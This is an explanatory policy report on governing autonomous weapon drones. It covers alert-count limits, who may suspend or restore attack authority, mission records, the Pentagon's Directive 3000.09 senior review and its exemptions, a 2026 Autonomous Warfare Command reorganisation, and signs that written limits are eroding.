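The commander can judge the risk of a single patrol, but a more senior official should also approve the combined risk of a programme of 500. The grant should name who takes over when the commander's shift ends. Stumborg and colleagues make continuous legal accountability one of their dimensions because fast operations can leave gaps in it.

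The limit of 12 alerts catches faults without anyone having to know which alerts are wrong. The software should produce about 6.7 alerts per patrol in the corner. If it performs as in testing and its errors are independent, it would produce more than 12 in fewer than one patrol in 1,000. A higher count suggests that something has changed, such as the arrival of a convoy of crane lorries. The limit would not catch a fault that made the software miss launchers.

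Any supervisor should be able to suspend the authority to attack, but only someone more senior than the signatory should be able to restore it, and only after an investigation. If the problem was a poorly trained reviewer, the army can train or replace that person, but if the software is at fault, every drone that uses it should stop attacking.

Investigators need records from before the mission that show where the software and its data came from, who changed them and which tests they passed. During the mission, the system should record each image, score and position, the age of the information, the reviewer's decision and how long it took, and any override. The drone should send copies as it flies, since investigators may never recover it if it crashes.

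Liang reports that the Senate's draft defence bill would create a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. In the patrol's corner, a good reviewer would reject about 156 false alerts over 100 patrols, and engineers could learn from each of these near misses. The records won't show which approved attacks were mistakes unless someone also checks what the drones hit.

### The Pentagon's senior review

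Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before any commander can use them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires the undersecretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve such a weapon before formal development. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, from the same officials except that the undersecretary for acquisition replaces the undersecretary for research.

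The directive exempts several groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against objects, when attacks come too fast or in too great numbers
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects

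The ship's gun is therefore exempt. The patrol's drones would need the review if the army intended to use their autonomous attack mode at all, even if this commander required approval for each attack. The city drone would need it too. An approved weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

There is little public evidence of how strict the review is. In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review. Stumborg and colleagues reported the same in December 2021. An official said in August 2023 that the process had started, but the Pentagon would not name any weapon under review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

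Breaking Defense suggests that the early lack of reviews may mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that officials had granted waivers. The deputy defense secretary can waive most of the review for "urgent military need". Congress has since passed a provision on notification of these waivers, listed in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The Senate's 2027 draft would write the review into law, so the Pentagon could not abolish it by rewriting its own directive.

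Shanahan argues that outsiders underestimate the ordinary scrutiny every US weapon gets, including legal reviews throughout its life. That may be true, and the senior review adds to that scrutiny. But the Pentagon discloses neither approvals nor refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether the senior review has ever stopped a weapon.

### The 2026 reorganisation

The Pentagon is also changing who buys and fields these weapons. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems at the start of July 2026. On September 30 he announced a much larger change, an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the command would have "service-like authorities" and combine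 procurement with operations.

A team named Project Agincourt is setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets deadlines of January 7, 2027, for nominating a commander and October 1, 2027, for the command to begin operating. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

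By the summer, Congress had not decided whether to let the Pentagon create a robotics command. The Senate's draft included that option but the House's did not, and Federal Budget IQ expected negotiators to decide. According to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, Senate language would make the commander the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems.

None of these announcements changes who conducts the senior review, but they could weaken independent testing, because the same command might buy a weapon, test it and use it in combat. The Senate draft would also have the Pentagon's testing office check that these weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. However, a single command could collect incident records from every service and fix faults quickly, which is harder when each service runs its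 own drone programme. Whether the command improves safety will probably depend on whether someone outside it can see the test data and stop a weapon from being used.

Liang reports that the department has also told AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, under an order Hegseth issued on January 9. Commanders therefore can't count on a supplier's contract to forbid a use that their own grant of authority doesn't forbid.

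### Signs that the limits are failing

Authority can grow through small extensions without anyone deciding on the total increase. If a commander extends the permitted area by 10 percent after each successful patrol, the area more than doubles after eight extensions (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1). Each extension may be too small to count as the "substantial" change that triggers a new senior review. Reviewers should therefore compare each request with the conditions covered in the original testing rather than with the previous grant.

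Tan notes that some weapons can work fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. An inspector should find out whether removing human approval would take new software or just a changed setting, and who could change it.

Records may also show officials repeatedly renewing a grant without new evidence, or restoring authority a few hours after a suspension without finding the cause. Review times may shrink as alerts increase, and waivers for urgent need may become routine. Any one of these may have a good explanation, but several together suggest that the written limits no longer control how people use the weapon.

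### False precision

Critics of numerical assessment can reasonably object that figures such as 92 percent look more certain than they are. The 92 percent depends on how many false alerts the reviewer rejects. If the army measured the rejection rate on only 50 false alerts, the true share of attacks that hit launchers could plausibly be from 87 to 96 percent, so the patrol might fall short of the 90 percent requirement.

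Because of this uncertainty, even the low end of the range should have to pass. Until it does, the drones should only search. If the army tested the reviewer on 250 false alerts and the reviewer rejected 200, the low end would be just above 90 percent. Dropping the numbers and calling the reviewer "good" would leave the uncertainty in place and make it harder to notice.

The objection is stronger for numbers that come from judgement. Blanchard and colleagues say officials should consider "background knowledge", meaning how solid the evidence behind each estimate is. Testers can measure the false-alarm rate, and surveys could improve the assumption of two people per vehicle, but any estimate of the chance that a foreign government retaliates is mostly a guess. Officials can use such a guess to compare safeguards or as a reason to withhold authority, but they should not give a weapon more authority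 because the guessed risk is low.
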